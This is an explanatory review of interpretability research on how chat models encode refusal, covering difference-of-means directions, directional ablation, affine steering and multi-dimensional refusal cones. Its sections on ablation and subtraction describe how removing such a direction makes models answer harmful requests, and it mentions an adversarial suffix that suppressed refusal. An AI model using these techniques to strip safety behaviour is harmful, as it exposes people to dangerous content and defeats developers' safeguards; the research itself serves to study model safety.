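# Representing refusal inside language models: one mean direction or a subspace

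## Activations, directions and how a direction is tested

A large language model is a program that continues text, one small piece at a time. A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained further to follow instructions and to decline some of them. When a user asks for help with a phishing scam, a chat model usually replies that it cannot assist, which researchers call refusal. It answers harmless requests, such as one for two benefits of going to college. Researchers have looked for the cause of refusal in the numbers the model computes as it produces a reply, and these numbers differ measurably between harmful and harmless requests.

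Researchers disagree about whether a language model represents refusal with one direction or several. On one view, a single vector can turn refusal on and off. This vector is the average of the model's activations (its internal numbers) over many harmful requests, minus the average over harmless ones. On the other view, refusal occupies a subspace of several dimensions, and the vector is only one direction within it. Both views rely on the same geometry and the same two experiments.

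### From words to activations

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current chat models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers (32 of them in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, 80 in the 70-billion one). Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into the current one, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, then works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to the token's vector and do not replace it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the paper that set off the dispute, write the step for the token at position i in layer l as

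x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ), then xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ).

The running vector x is the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation, which equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Since layers only add to the stream, what one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

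Software wraps each request to a chat model in a chat template, which adds a marker before the request to open the user's turn, and markers after it to close that turn and open the assistant's. Most studies of refusal read activations at the template tokens that follow the request. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so activations at these closing tokens can draw on the whole request, while activations in the middle of the request carry no information about later words. The closing tokens also come directly before the first word of the reply. Because they are identical for every request, any difference in their activations between two prompts must come from the text before them.

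There is some direct evidence that these tokens matter. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, gave three models harmful requests with and without the closing template tokens. Removing the tokens lowered the refusal rate from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 7B, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, go further and propose that safety decisions rely too heavily on information the model gathers in the template region. Some of the drop that Zhao and colleagues measured may come from giving the models a prompt format that was rare in their training. Most refusals also survived the removal, so refusal can't depend entirely on the template tokens.

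### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks store concepts as directions. It goes back to a 2013 finding by Mikolov and colleagues that, in word vectors, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", so roughly the same vector separates the male word from the female word in both pairs. Elhage and colleagues gave the hypothesis its modern form in 2022. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 149 new papers that used the phrase in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

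The strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, looks false. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance. Refusal research needs the weak form, that some features are directions, but Lee and colleagues object that almost nothing could refute it. They argue that such a claim is meaningful only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the test data. Their best example is a network trained on the board game Othello. A linear classifier on its activations distinguished black pieces from white ones with 62–75% accuracy, while the same kind of classifier distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. The same worry applies to "refusal", since researchers can define it by the request, the reply or the reason for declining.

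Yao, Li and Liu (2026) note in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a linear feature can occupy a plane or a larger subspace, not only a single direction. So someone can accept the weak hypothesis and still hold either that refusal is one direction or that it is a larger subspace.

The geometry involves three operations, which can be shown in two dimensions. In this example, the activation is x = (5, 0) and the direction is r = (0.6, 0.8). The direction is a unit vector, meaning its length is 1, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.

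- The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results: r·x = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. With a unit vector r, this number measures how strongly x expresses r.
- Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths: 3 / (1 × 5) = 0.6. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites.
- The projection of x onto r is the part of x that lies along r: r(r·x) = 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4).

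In a space of thousands of dimensions, unlike in two, two random vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular. With 4,096 entries, their cosine is typically around 0.016 in size. A cosine near zero between two refusal directions is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to keep them separate, whereas a cosine of 0.3 is far larger than random directions would typically give. Cosines also depend on the scale of the axes. Doubling the second axis in the example changes r to (0.6, 1.6) and leaves x unchanged, so their cosine drops from 0.6 to about 0.35. Yao and colleagues make the general point that anyone who reports a cosine assumes a particular geometry, usually without stating it.

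### Removing a direction and adding it

The first of the two experiments is directional ablation. For a unit vector r, the experimenter replaces each activation by

x' = x − r(r·x).

In the example x' = (5, 0) − (1.8, 2.4) = (3.2, −2.4), and its dot product with r is 0. Everything at right angles to r stays as it was. Arditi and colleagues do this at every layer and every token, so that no later layer can bring the direction back. The second experiment is activation addition:

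x' = x + αr,

where the number α sets the strength. With α = 5 the example gives (8, 4), and the dot product with r rises from 3 to 8. Addition usually happens at a single layer.

Ablation tests whether r is necessary for refusal. If a model stops refusing harmful requests once r is removed, its refusals depended on r. Addition tests whether r is sufficient, which it is if strengthening r makes a model refuse harmless requests. With r added, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues report that one direction passes both tests in each of the 13 models they tried, and they call it necessary and sufficient for refusal.

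Those words are stronger than the tests justify. A successful ablation shows that refusals of the tested prompts depend on something along r, but other directions may matter too. A successful addition shows that pushing activations along r can produce refusals, though ordinary refusals may arise in some other way. Most importantly, a second direction could also pass both tests. Much of the later work concerns whether several directions do, which would make "the" refusal direction a misnomer.

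Yao and colleagues observe that ablation depends only on the line the vector lies along, whereas the vector's length also matters when it is added, because it sets how far the activation moves. Subtraction, which is addition with a negative α, also differs from ablation. It shifts every activation by the same amount, while ablation removes each activation's own component along r. In the example, subtracting 3r would bring x to zero along r, but an activation that started at 1 would end up at −2.

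*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) uses both tests to define a refusal direction. Refusal must become steadily more likely as α grows, and ablating the direction must make the model answer harmful prompts while its behaviour on harmless ones stays normal.

### Why a probe is not enough

A direction can also be used to read activations, which is much easier. A probe is a direction w whose dot product with an activation gives a score that is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. Good probes are easy to find, but a probe can succeed by tracking anything that correlates with harm, such as vocabulary or topic, even if the model doesn't use it to decide whether to refuse.

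A second reason is statistical. Suppose that harmful and harmless activations differ on average by (2, 2), and that within each group the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variance 4 in the first and 1 in the second. The Fisher discriminant, the classic best linear separator, divides each coordinate of the difference by its variance and gets (0.5, 2). The second coordinate gets four times the weight of the first because it is less noisy, but the shift that moves the average harmless activation to the average harmful one is still (2, 2).

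Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether this matters in practice. In three models, they tried a continuous range of directions, from a discriminant of this kind to the difference of averages, both as probes and as vectors added to the activations. Addition worked better with directions closer to the difference of averages, and this pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, so the result applies to refusal only by analogy.

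*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced the internal features that feed a probe and those that feed the output of a small Llama model. Removing features that fed only the probe generally changed the probe's score but never the model's top prediction, while removing features that fed only the output changed the prediction every time and barely changed the score. A clear separation between harmful and harmless prompts inside a model is therefore a reason to run the causal tests, but it can't replace them.

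### Scoring the replies

Both tests produce text that someone has to classify as a refusal or not. The simplest method is to search for phrases from a list. Arditi and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains any of twelve strings, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot". The refusal rate is the share of replies that match. Such lists remain in use; *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) relies on ten strings, nearly all of them among those twelve. Refusing a harmless prompt is an error called over-refusal, which researchers often measure with XSTest, a benchmark that includes innocent requests with alarming wording, along the lines of how to "kill" the lights in a room.

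A quicker measure doesn't require generating a reply. If P is the total probability the model gives to first tokens that usually open a refusal, the measure is log(P / (1 − P)). It is above zero when the model is more likely than not to begin with one of those tokens. Arditi and colleagues use this measure to screen prompts and candidate directions, but they score full replies for their main results.

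The alternative to matching refusal phrases is to have a second model, called a judge, read the reply. On harmful prompts, the judge often checks whether the reply contains harmful content rather than whether it declines the request. Arditi and colleagues report both scores because they can disagree. One model, with its refusal direction removed, was asked for proof that the Earth is flat and explained that the Earth is round, so its reply contained neither a refusal phrase nor harmful content. Another reply opened with a stock refusal but then outlined the requested break-in, so the phrase list recorded a refusal and the judge recorded unsafe content.

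*Genesis Steering* (2026) used both a judge and a phrase pattern to detect refusals in 28,400 replies to harmless requests. The two gave the same verdict on 85.2% of the replies, but the judge classed 46.3% as refusals and the phrase pattern 34.4%. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared both methods with human labels on 401 XSTest replies where the annotators agreed. The classifier WildGuard matched the human labels 96.3% of the time and phrase matching 90.0%.

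That favours judges, but only judges designed to detect refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) used a harmful-content classifier to measure over-refusal, and on fine-tuned Gemma models it usually found less than a phrase list did. This is expected, because a polite refusal to explain a recipe is safe content. On the base model, which had not learned the stock refusal phrases, the classifier found more over-refusal (3.2%) than the phrase list did (0.4%).

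Partial refusals are also hard to score. The first judge in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) wrongly flagged replies that declined the core request and then offered general information, and the researchers had to rewrite its instructions. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) counts such replies as half a refusal. Human raters sometimes disagree too. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), they gave the same verdict on refusal for 90.3% of replies. The study's main judge matched the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 replies, but for one random control intervention it reported a 32.3% attack success rate, far higher than the humans found.

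Many results come from tests on 100 harmful prompts. With that sample size and a true refusal rate of 50%, the standard error is five percentage points. A gain of two or three points from an extra dimension, measured on one set of 100 prompts with one scorer, is therefore weak evidence that the dimension helps.

Finally, an intervention can end refusals by damaging the model so badly that it no longer writes coherent text. One check is to compare the model's next-token probabilities on harmless text with and without the intervention, usually by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the two distributions are the same. Another is to rerun ordinary benchmarks. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from 13 models, scores on general tests fell by less than a point on average, though Qwen 7B fell from 48.1% to 41.8% on school mathematics.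 All 13 models did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues suspect that this is because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse, and they acknowledge that every measure of coherence they used has flaws.

Side effects matter most when comparing directions, because a stronger intervention increases both the intended effect and the side effects. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare directions only at an equal divergence on neutral sentences, though they warn that equal disturbance on neutral text need not mean equal disturbance on the task itself. Comparisons between one vector and several need some similar control, because otherwise the larger intervention may score better merely by disturbing the model more.

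## The case for one direction: the difference of two means

The simplest account of refusal is that all harmful requests shift a chat model's activations in the same direction, and that this shift makes the model refuse. If so, averaging activations should be enough to find that direction. Arditi and colleagues found refusal directions this way in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Anyone who argues for more dimensions has to explain why such a crude method works so well.

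### Two averages and a subtraction

The method needs a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. At each layer l and each closing template token i, the experimenter averages the model's activations over each set, which gives μᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ for the harmful prompts and νᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ for the harmless ones. The difference in means is

rᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = μᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ − νᵢ⁽ˡ⁾.

The vector points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, and its length is the distance between them. Adding it at full length therefore moves the harmless average onto the harmful average.

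Arditi and colleagues averaged over 128 harmful prompts and 128 harmless ones. The harmful prompts came from public test collections, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of instructions to do everyday tasks, such as writing a Memorial Day speech.

With 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, the difference of means can estimate a vector with thousands of entries because most of the variation between prompts averages out. Suppose the activation on a harmful prompt is a + d + e, where a is common to all prompts, d is the shift that harmful prompts share, and e is specific to the prompt, such as the effect of its topic or length. The activation on a harmless prompt is a + e, with a different e. Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean removes a and leaves d, plus a small error because the e's largely cancel. If e has standard deviation σ in some entry, the error in that entry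 of the difference is about σ√(2/128), or σ/8.

Averaging can't remove systematic differences between the two sets of prompts. If the harmful prompts are mostly about crime and the harmless ones mostly about grammar and speeches, the difference of means partly reflects topic. Chat models refuse nearly all the harmful prompts and answer nearly all the harmless ones, so the vector could reflect the recognition of harm, the decision to refuse, or both.

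The method also assumes that there is a single d. Suppose instead that half of the harmful prompts shift activations by (4, 0) and the other half by (0, 4). The average shift is (2, 2), which no prompt produces. Ablating that direction from a shift of (4, 0) leaves (2, −2), about 71% of the original length. The one-direction view therefore requires either that harmful prompts share one shift or that, when the model refuses, later layers respond only to the shared part, here (2, 2). The averages alone can't show whether either is true.

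### Choosing one vector from the candidates

Each combination of layer and closing token has its own difference in means, so Llama 3 8B, with 32 layers and five closing tokens, has 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues compared them on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. To qualify, a candidate had to make the model refuse harmless prompts when added, and ablating it had to leave next-token probabilities on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. From the candidates that qualified, they chose the one whose ablation most reduced refusal of harmful prompts. They excluded the last layers because a vector there could stop refusals just by blocking the word "I", which begins most of them.

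The table shows how the chosen vector performed in each model. The refusal scores are the quick log-odds measure described earlier, averaged over the 32 prompts, so a score above zero means refusal is more likely than not. The last two columns show how removing the direction changes scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on TruthfulQA, in percentage points.

| Model | Refusal score, harmful prompts, direction removed | Refusal score, harmless prompts, direction added | Divergence on harmless prompts, direction removed | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
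|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | −4.4 | 1.6 | 0.077 | −0.1 | −4.6 |
| Qwen 7B | −5.4 | 1.1 | 0.069 | −2.0 | −3.7 |
| Qwen 14B | −5.1 | 1.6 | 0.014 | +0.2 | −2.5 |
| Qwen 72B | −4.2 | 1.9 | 0.034 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| Yi 6B | −6.7 | 2.0 | 0.046 | −0.6 | −5.9 |
| Yi 34B | −11.1 | 1.9 | 0.069 | −1.4 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 2B | −14.4 | 6.7 | 0.067 | −0.1 | −5.4 |
| Gemma 7B | −12.2 | 6.9 | 0.091 | +0.1 | −2.4 |
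| Llama 2 7B | −5.3 | 5.9 | 0.073 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | −4.4 | 2.8 | 0.092 | 0.0 | −1.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | −4.6 | 5.2 | 0.036 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | −9.7 | 7.7 | 0.064 | −0.8 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | −7.8 | 0.1 | 0.021 | −0.1 | −2.3 |

On this measure, removing the direction suppresses refusal in every model tested. Even the weakest result, −4.2 in Qwen 72B, corresponds to a refusal probability of about 1.4%. Adding the direction works less consistently. The score reaches 7.7 in Llama 3 8B, a refusal probability of over 99.9%, but only 0.1 in Llama 3 70B, or about 53%. So in some models, the evidence that the direction is sufficient for refusal is weaker than the evidence that it is necessary.

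These scores slightly overstate how well the vectors work, because the same prompts were used to choose them. The search also shows only that at least one difference in means controls refusal, not that every one does, and Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as an existence proof. They say their extraction method is probably not optimal, and Wollschläger and colleagues later used gradients instead of averages to find other directions that control refusal.

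### Results on new prompts

Arditi and colleagues tested the models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions that were not used to find the vector. Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful ones. Ablating the vector lowered refusal in all 13 models. In Llama 3 8B, for which the paper gives exact figures, the refusal rate fell from 95% to 1%, and the share of replies that a judge model classed as safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list present continuous verbs, saying that doing so would be "illegal and unethical".

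With the direction removed, Llama 3 8B could still repeat the sentence "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb" when asked, which suggests that ablation doesn't simply block stock refusal phrases. The model also evidently kept much of its knowledge about harmful requests. Given five requests and asked which it would reject, it picked the same three as before ablation, though its reasons no longer made sense.

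On general benchmarks other than TruthfulQA, removing the direction lowered scores by more than chance would explain only for Qwen 7B and Yi 34B. A lower TruthfulQA score can mean that a model accepts a premise it used to reject. For example, when asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, while the model with the direction removed suggested that officials might fear a public panic.

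Subtracting the vector harmed the model more than ablating it did. Arditi and colleagues measured how well Llama 3 8B predicted its own normal answers to harmless prompts. Ablation raised the loss from 0.195 to 0.213 and subtraction raised it to 0.441 (lower is better), although both cut refusal to 1%. Subtraction did worse on this test in all 13 models. Subtraction moves harmless activations as far as harmful ones, so they end up far from anything the model normally computes.

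*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) tested on newer models whether any ablation could have the same effect simply by disturbing the model. Ablating up to ten random directions did not change the refusal rates of Qwen3 8B and 14B. In the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B, it raised the success rate on harmful prompts from 22% to 45%, so disturbance may explain part of the mean vector's effect there (20% to 80%). In Qwen2.5 7B, ablating the mean vector raised the success rate from 1% to 65%, which is a large effect for one direction but still leaves about a third of the harmful prompts without a harmful answer.

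Some further evidence comes from cases where nobody edited the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues found a string of nonsense text that made Qwen 1.8B comply when placed after a harmful request. The string also lowered the activations' cosine with the refusal direction to about the level of harmless prompts, while random text of the same length didn't. This result covers only one string in one model. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with vectors meant to change unrelated traits, such as sycophancy. In five models, the vectors' cosine with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in their effect on compliance with harmful requests, but in the smallest model it explained almost none.

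The effect of removing the refusal direction can depend on the system prompt, the text a developer places before the user's request. Llama 2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from Llama 2 7B and gave the model 159 harmful requests. It produced harmful replies to 79.9% of them without the system prompt but only 22.6% with it. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. A system prompt made little difference to Qwen models, even when it was Llama 2's. Some of the Llama 2 replies not counted as harmful may have been harmless answers rather than refusals. Still, the direction seems unlikely to be strictly necessary for refusal if a paragraph of instructions restores most of the safe behaviour without it.

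Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for its effect, and accept that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing with a simple name. Their comparison with base models, which have had no chat training and do not refuse, supports this caution. In the four base models they checked, harmful prompts already produced activations with high cosine similarity to the direction taken from the corresponding chat model. This suggests that the direction exists before the model learns to refuse, and that later training connects it to refusal.

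### Where zero should be

Ablation sets an activation's component along r to zero. This makes sense if zero means "no refusal", but nothing guarantees that it does. Typical activations can lie far from zero, and harmless prompts can have a sizeable component along r. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, therefore measure the component from the harmless average. If m is that average, r the unit vector and d the full difference in means, their intervention is

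x' = x − r(r·x) + r(r·m) + αd.

An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and the constant here is r(r·m). Setting α to 0 gives every activation the average harmless prompt's component along r, and setting it to 1 gives the average harmful prompt's component.

Suppose again that r = (0.6, 0.8), and that the harmless average is m = (10, 5), so r·m = 10. A harmful prompt has the activation x = (13, 9), with r·x = 15. Ordinary ablation subtracts 15r and gives (4, −3), whose component along r is 0. Along r, this result is 10 below the harmless average, while the original activation was 5 above it. The affine version with α = 0 subtracts only 5r and gives (10, 5), which is the harmless average.

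*MidSteer* (2026) proves that, under two conditions, ordinary ablation is the smallest edit, by average squared distance, that removes all linear correlation between the activations and a concept. The activations must have a mean of zero and unit covariance (equal spread in every direction and no correlation between entries). Real activations usually satisfy neither condition. The affine version of ablation corrects for the mean but not the covariance.

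Marshall and colleagues tried their intervention on ten open models. They wanted a given α to produce the same behaviour whatever the prompt. Plain addition doesn't achieve this because it has no effect at α = 0, where Llama 3 8B still refuses to create a botnet but gives advice on changing careers. With the affine version, the model answered both requests at α = 0 and refused both at α = 1. The clearest gain was in a version of RWKV, a recurrent network. Ordinary ablation reduced its output to strings of digits and word fragments, while the affine version produced readable text.

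The control was imperfect. In practice α worked best slightly below 0 and slightly above 1, and some models were hard to control with any method. Marshall and colleagues picked the layer by looking at the results, and a poor choice led to no effect or to nonsense. They suggest that the vectors may be flawed, or that ablating one direction doesn't fully erase the information, in which case refusal could involve further dimensions. But LEACE, a more thorough method of erasure, did not help in early tests and often made the results worse. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) edited only the last layer of eight models and found that the affine version changed many harmless answers in models where the refusal direction overlaps strongly with the average activation.

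The affine refinement is consistent with the one-direction view, since it moves the zero point and keeps the single direction. It also matters when comparing a single direction with larger subspaces, because a direction measured from the wrong zero point can perform badly. A method with more dimensions can then look better even if refusal is one-dimensional.

### Dose and response in eight models

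The two prompt collections behind the usual vector differ in many ways besides harm. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, avoided this by comparing each prompt with itself. They took 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words, such as "bomb" and "garden", and added each word to the end of each prompt. For every pair, they subtracted the activation with the neutral word from the activation with the harmful one, at the last two tokens before the reply, which cancels out the prompt's own content. The average of the results is again a difference in means, but it contrasts words rather than requests.

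This design directly tests the assumption of one shared shift. In Qwen3.5 4B, Zhang and colleagues split the squared length of the differences into four parts. At the first of the two tokens, 30% belonged to the shift common to all prompts and words, 32% depended on the prompt, 15% on the word and 23% on the combination of the two. At the second token, the common part was only 21%. So most of the change in the activations is not a shared offset. For 21 of the 24 words, however, the average shift pointed in a similar direction to the common one, with a cosine of 0.82 to 0.96. The exceptions were "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade", which also had the weakest effect on refusal.

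The causal test covered eight models with up to 27 billion parameters, with a separate direction for each. It ran on 136 combinations of prompts and harmful words that were not used to fit the directions. The test added or subtracted a multiple of the model's average shift in one layer, at the same two tokens. Subtracting 1.5 times the shift from prompts with the harmful word lowered refusal by 9 to 28 percentage points. Adding the same amount to prompts without the word raised refusal by 4 to 39 points. Half the amount also lowered and raised refusal in every model, but by less. This graded response is what one would expect if refusal depends on some quantity along the direction, and an on-off test can't show it.

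The study used two kinds of random control. In the first, random directions of equal length, at right angles to the model's own refusal direction, changed refusal by at most two points. This test is fairly easy to pass, because a model may be insensitive to most random directions. For a harder test, Zhang and colleagues strengthened a random direction until it disturbed the model's predictions on harmless prompts as much as the real direction did, which took 1.7 to 4.7 times the strength. The real direction still lowered refusal more in all eight models.

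Under the harder control, the real direction's margin over the random one varied widely between models. In Qwen3.5 2B and 4B, the random direction did almost nothing. In the 9B and 27B versions, the real direction lowered refusal by 22 and 25 points, 11 more than the random direction in each case, so the random direction achieved about half of the effect. Each model had only one random direction of this kind, so this result could be due to chance. If it holds up, a fair part of a strong intervention's effect in the larger models has little to do with the direction chosen.

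Subtracting the direction removed between 41% (Llama 3.2 3B) and 92% (Qwen3.5 0.8B and Phi-4-mini) of the rise in refusal that the harmful word had caused. These percentages apply only to the effect of one added word, and to subtracting one fixed dose of the direction at two tokens in one layer. They don't measure how much of refusal as a whole the direction explains.

The dose lowered refusal by nearly the same amount in all three models (11 points in Llama, 10 in Qwen3.5 0.8B and 9 in Phi-4-mini). Llama's share is lower because the word itself had raised refusal by about 27 points there, and by only 10 or 11 in the other two. A larger dose, or the same dose at more tokens, might have removed more of the effect in Llama. The remaining 59% could also lie in a second direction, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

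This study doesn't show that a single vector accounts for the whole effect of a harmful word, because at the tested dose it never did. Further tests on Qwen3.5 4B are a bigger problem for the one-direction view. When Zhang and colleagues raised the dose to three times the average shift, refusal fell by 21.5 points from 88.6% on harmless prompts that merely sound alarming, but by only 4.1 points from 98.6% on plainly harmful prompts. In this model, the direction has a real influence on borderline cases but very little on clear ones.

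That is much smaller than the drop from 95% to 1% that Arditi and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B. The two results don't contradict each other, because Arditi and colleagues ablated at every layer and token and took their direction from whole requests. Either the smaller intervention left the model other ways to produce a refusal, or a direction built from single words captures only part of what a harmful request changes. To test whether the missing part needs more dimensions, a different experiment would have to measure steering dimensionality, the smallest number of directions that can reliably induce and suppress refusal.

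## The case for a cone: many directions that each control refusal

Averaging yields one vector for each layer and token, so it can't show whether other directions would control refusal just as well. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for such directions in seven open chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They specified the effects a refusal direction should have and used an optimiser to find vectors with those effects. They found many, some at right angles to the mean vector, and concluded that several mechanisms drive refusal. The evidence that many directions control refusal is good, but the evidence that several mechanisms drive it is much weaker.

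### Finding a direction by its effects

The search uses gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. The optimiser measures an error, calculates how a small change in each number would alter it, adjusts all the numbers to reduce it, and repeats. Here the model itself stays fixed. The only numbers that change are the entries of a vector r, which start out random. The error is small when r has three effects:

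- Adding r at one layer makes the model refuse harmless instructions.
- Ablating r makes the model answer harmful instructions that it would normally refuse.
- Ablating r leaves the model's next-token probabilities on harmless instructions nearly unchanged.

Wollschläger and colleagues call the two ablation effects together "surgical ablation". They also require monotonic scaling, meaning that refusal rises steadily as more of r is added. The search adds r at only one strength, so it doesn't guarantee monotonic scaling, and they checked this separately by varying the strength.

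A vector can push a model into refusing even if the model's ordinary refusals barely depend on it. When a search in Llama 3 8B aimed only to find a vector that induces refusal, ablating that vector produced harmful answers to about 20% of harmful prompts. When the search also aimed for a vector whose ablation stops refusal, the figure was above 80%.

The optimiser also needs target replies, which Wollschläger and colleagues generated with the mean vector. They used the model's replies with the vector ablated as examples of compliance, and its replies with the vector added as examples of refusal. In effect, this trains each new direction to change the model's replies in the same way as the mean vector.

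The table compares the two kinds of vector. The middle columns give the percentage success rate on harmful prompts, as scored by a judge model. The last two columns give the drop in TruthfulQA score, in points, after each ablation. Ablating the mean vector had lowered scores most on this benchmark.

| Model | Success rate, no intervention | Success rate, mean vector ablated | Success rate, gradient-found vector ablated | TruthfulQA loss, mean vector | TruthfulQA loss, gradient-found vector |
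|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.5 | 78.6 | 79.9 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3 | 79.1 | 76.8 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.9 | 79.7 | 80.3 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.4 | 53.1 | 53.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 8.4 | 68.5 | 67.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.1 | 69.2 | 69.3 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 4.9 | 76.2 | 75.7 | 7.5 | 2.9 |

The two vectors are equally effective under ablation, with an average success rate of 72% each. The gradient-found vector does better under subtraction, at 70% against 66%. The vectors differ most clearly in their side effects, as the gradient-found vector's drop in TruthfulQA performance is about 40% smaller on average, ranging from 10% smaller in Qwen 2.5 3B to about 60% smaller in Qwen 2.5 14B. Its changes on other benchmarks are mostly smaller too, but Gemma 2 2B lost 1.2 points on MMLU with the gradient-found vector and almost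 nothing with the mean vector.

The improved vector's fewer side effects are expected, because the search penalises changes on harmless prompts and averaging doesn't. The result suggests that part of the mean vector has little to do with refusal and may reflect something else, such as topic. This counts against averaging as a way to estimate a direction, but not against the one-direction view, since the improved vector is also a single direction.

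Searching with gradient descent also lets the experimenter choose the layer and still limit side effects. In Qwen 2.5 7B, by contrast, only one of the mean vectors from all the layers and tokens passed the screening for usable refusal directions. The number of good mean vectors in a model is therefore weak evidence of how many refusal directions it has.

### From one direction to a cone

Wollschläger and colleagues then extended the search from a single vector to a whole region. They looked for N unit vectors b₁, …, b_N, all at right angles to one another, such that every vector in the set

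R_N = { λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N : every λᵢ ≥ 0 }, excluding the zero vector,

is a refusal direction. This set is a refusal cone, and the b's are its basis. If the basis is (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative.

The weights λᵢ can't be negative because adding a refusal direction has to make refusal more likely. If adding b₁ or b₂ does this, adding b₁ + b₂ should too. But adding b₁ − b₂ pushes the model both towards refusal and away from it, and the two effects may cancel.

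Claiming that a cone controls refusal is weaker than claiming that every direction in a subspace does, because the cone includes only directions with no negative weights. In a five-dimensional subspace, that is one direction in 32. The tests also remove only one direction from the cone at a time, so a five-dimensional cone means that many single directions can each stop refusals on their own, not that stopping refusals takes five directions.

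To find a cone, the optimiser repeatedly draws random directions from it, measures the same error as before for these and for the basis vectors, and adjusts the basis. It checks the basis vectors separately because they form the edges of the cone, where control of refusal tends to fail first. After each step, the optimiser restores the right angles between the basis vectors to keep them from collapsing onto one line. Because the search imposes these right angles, they are not a finding about the model. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) objects that requiring right angles favours geometric separation, when refusal may consist of several closely related directions.

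Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and measuring the effect of ablating each one. They report refusal cones with up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. But the weakest of the sampled directions lost much of their effect as the number of dimensions grew. In Gemma 2 2B, their effect fell sharply at five dimensions, and Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that this model doesn't support a five-dimensional cone.

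Under the strict definition, every direction in a cone must control refusal. When Wollschläger and colleagues found no basis in which every vector worked, they kept the one whose samples were most effective. Some of the larger cones may therefore be regions where most, but not all, directions control refusal.

Across four sizes of Qwen 2.5, the weakest directions lost effectiveness in every model, but faster in the smaller ones. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that a wider residual stream, with 5,120 entries in the 14B model against 1,536 in the 1.5B model, leaves room for more refusal directions at right angles to each other. Lack of room can't be the whole explanation, since 1,536 dimensions easily hold five such directions.

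Inducing refusal was easier than stopping it. Most directions from the Qwen cones made the models refuse harmless requests when added, even in cones whose weakest directions were poor at stopping refusal when ablated. This fits the earlier result from Llama 3 8B, where a vector that induced refusal did little when ablated. Counting every direction that can trigger refusal would therefore overstate how many refusal depends on.

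*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* reran the cone search on Qwen2.5 7B and three Qwen3 models. Ablating five directions instead of one raised the success rate by 3 to 11 percentage points.

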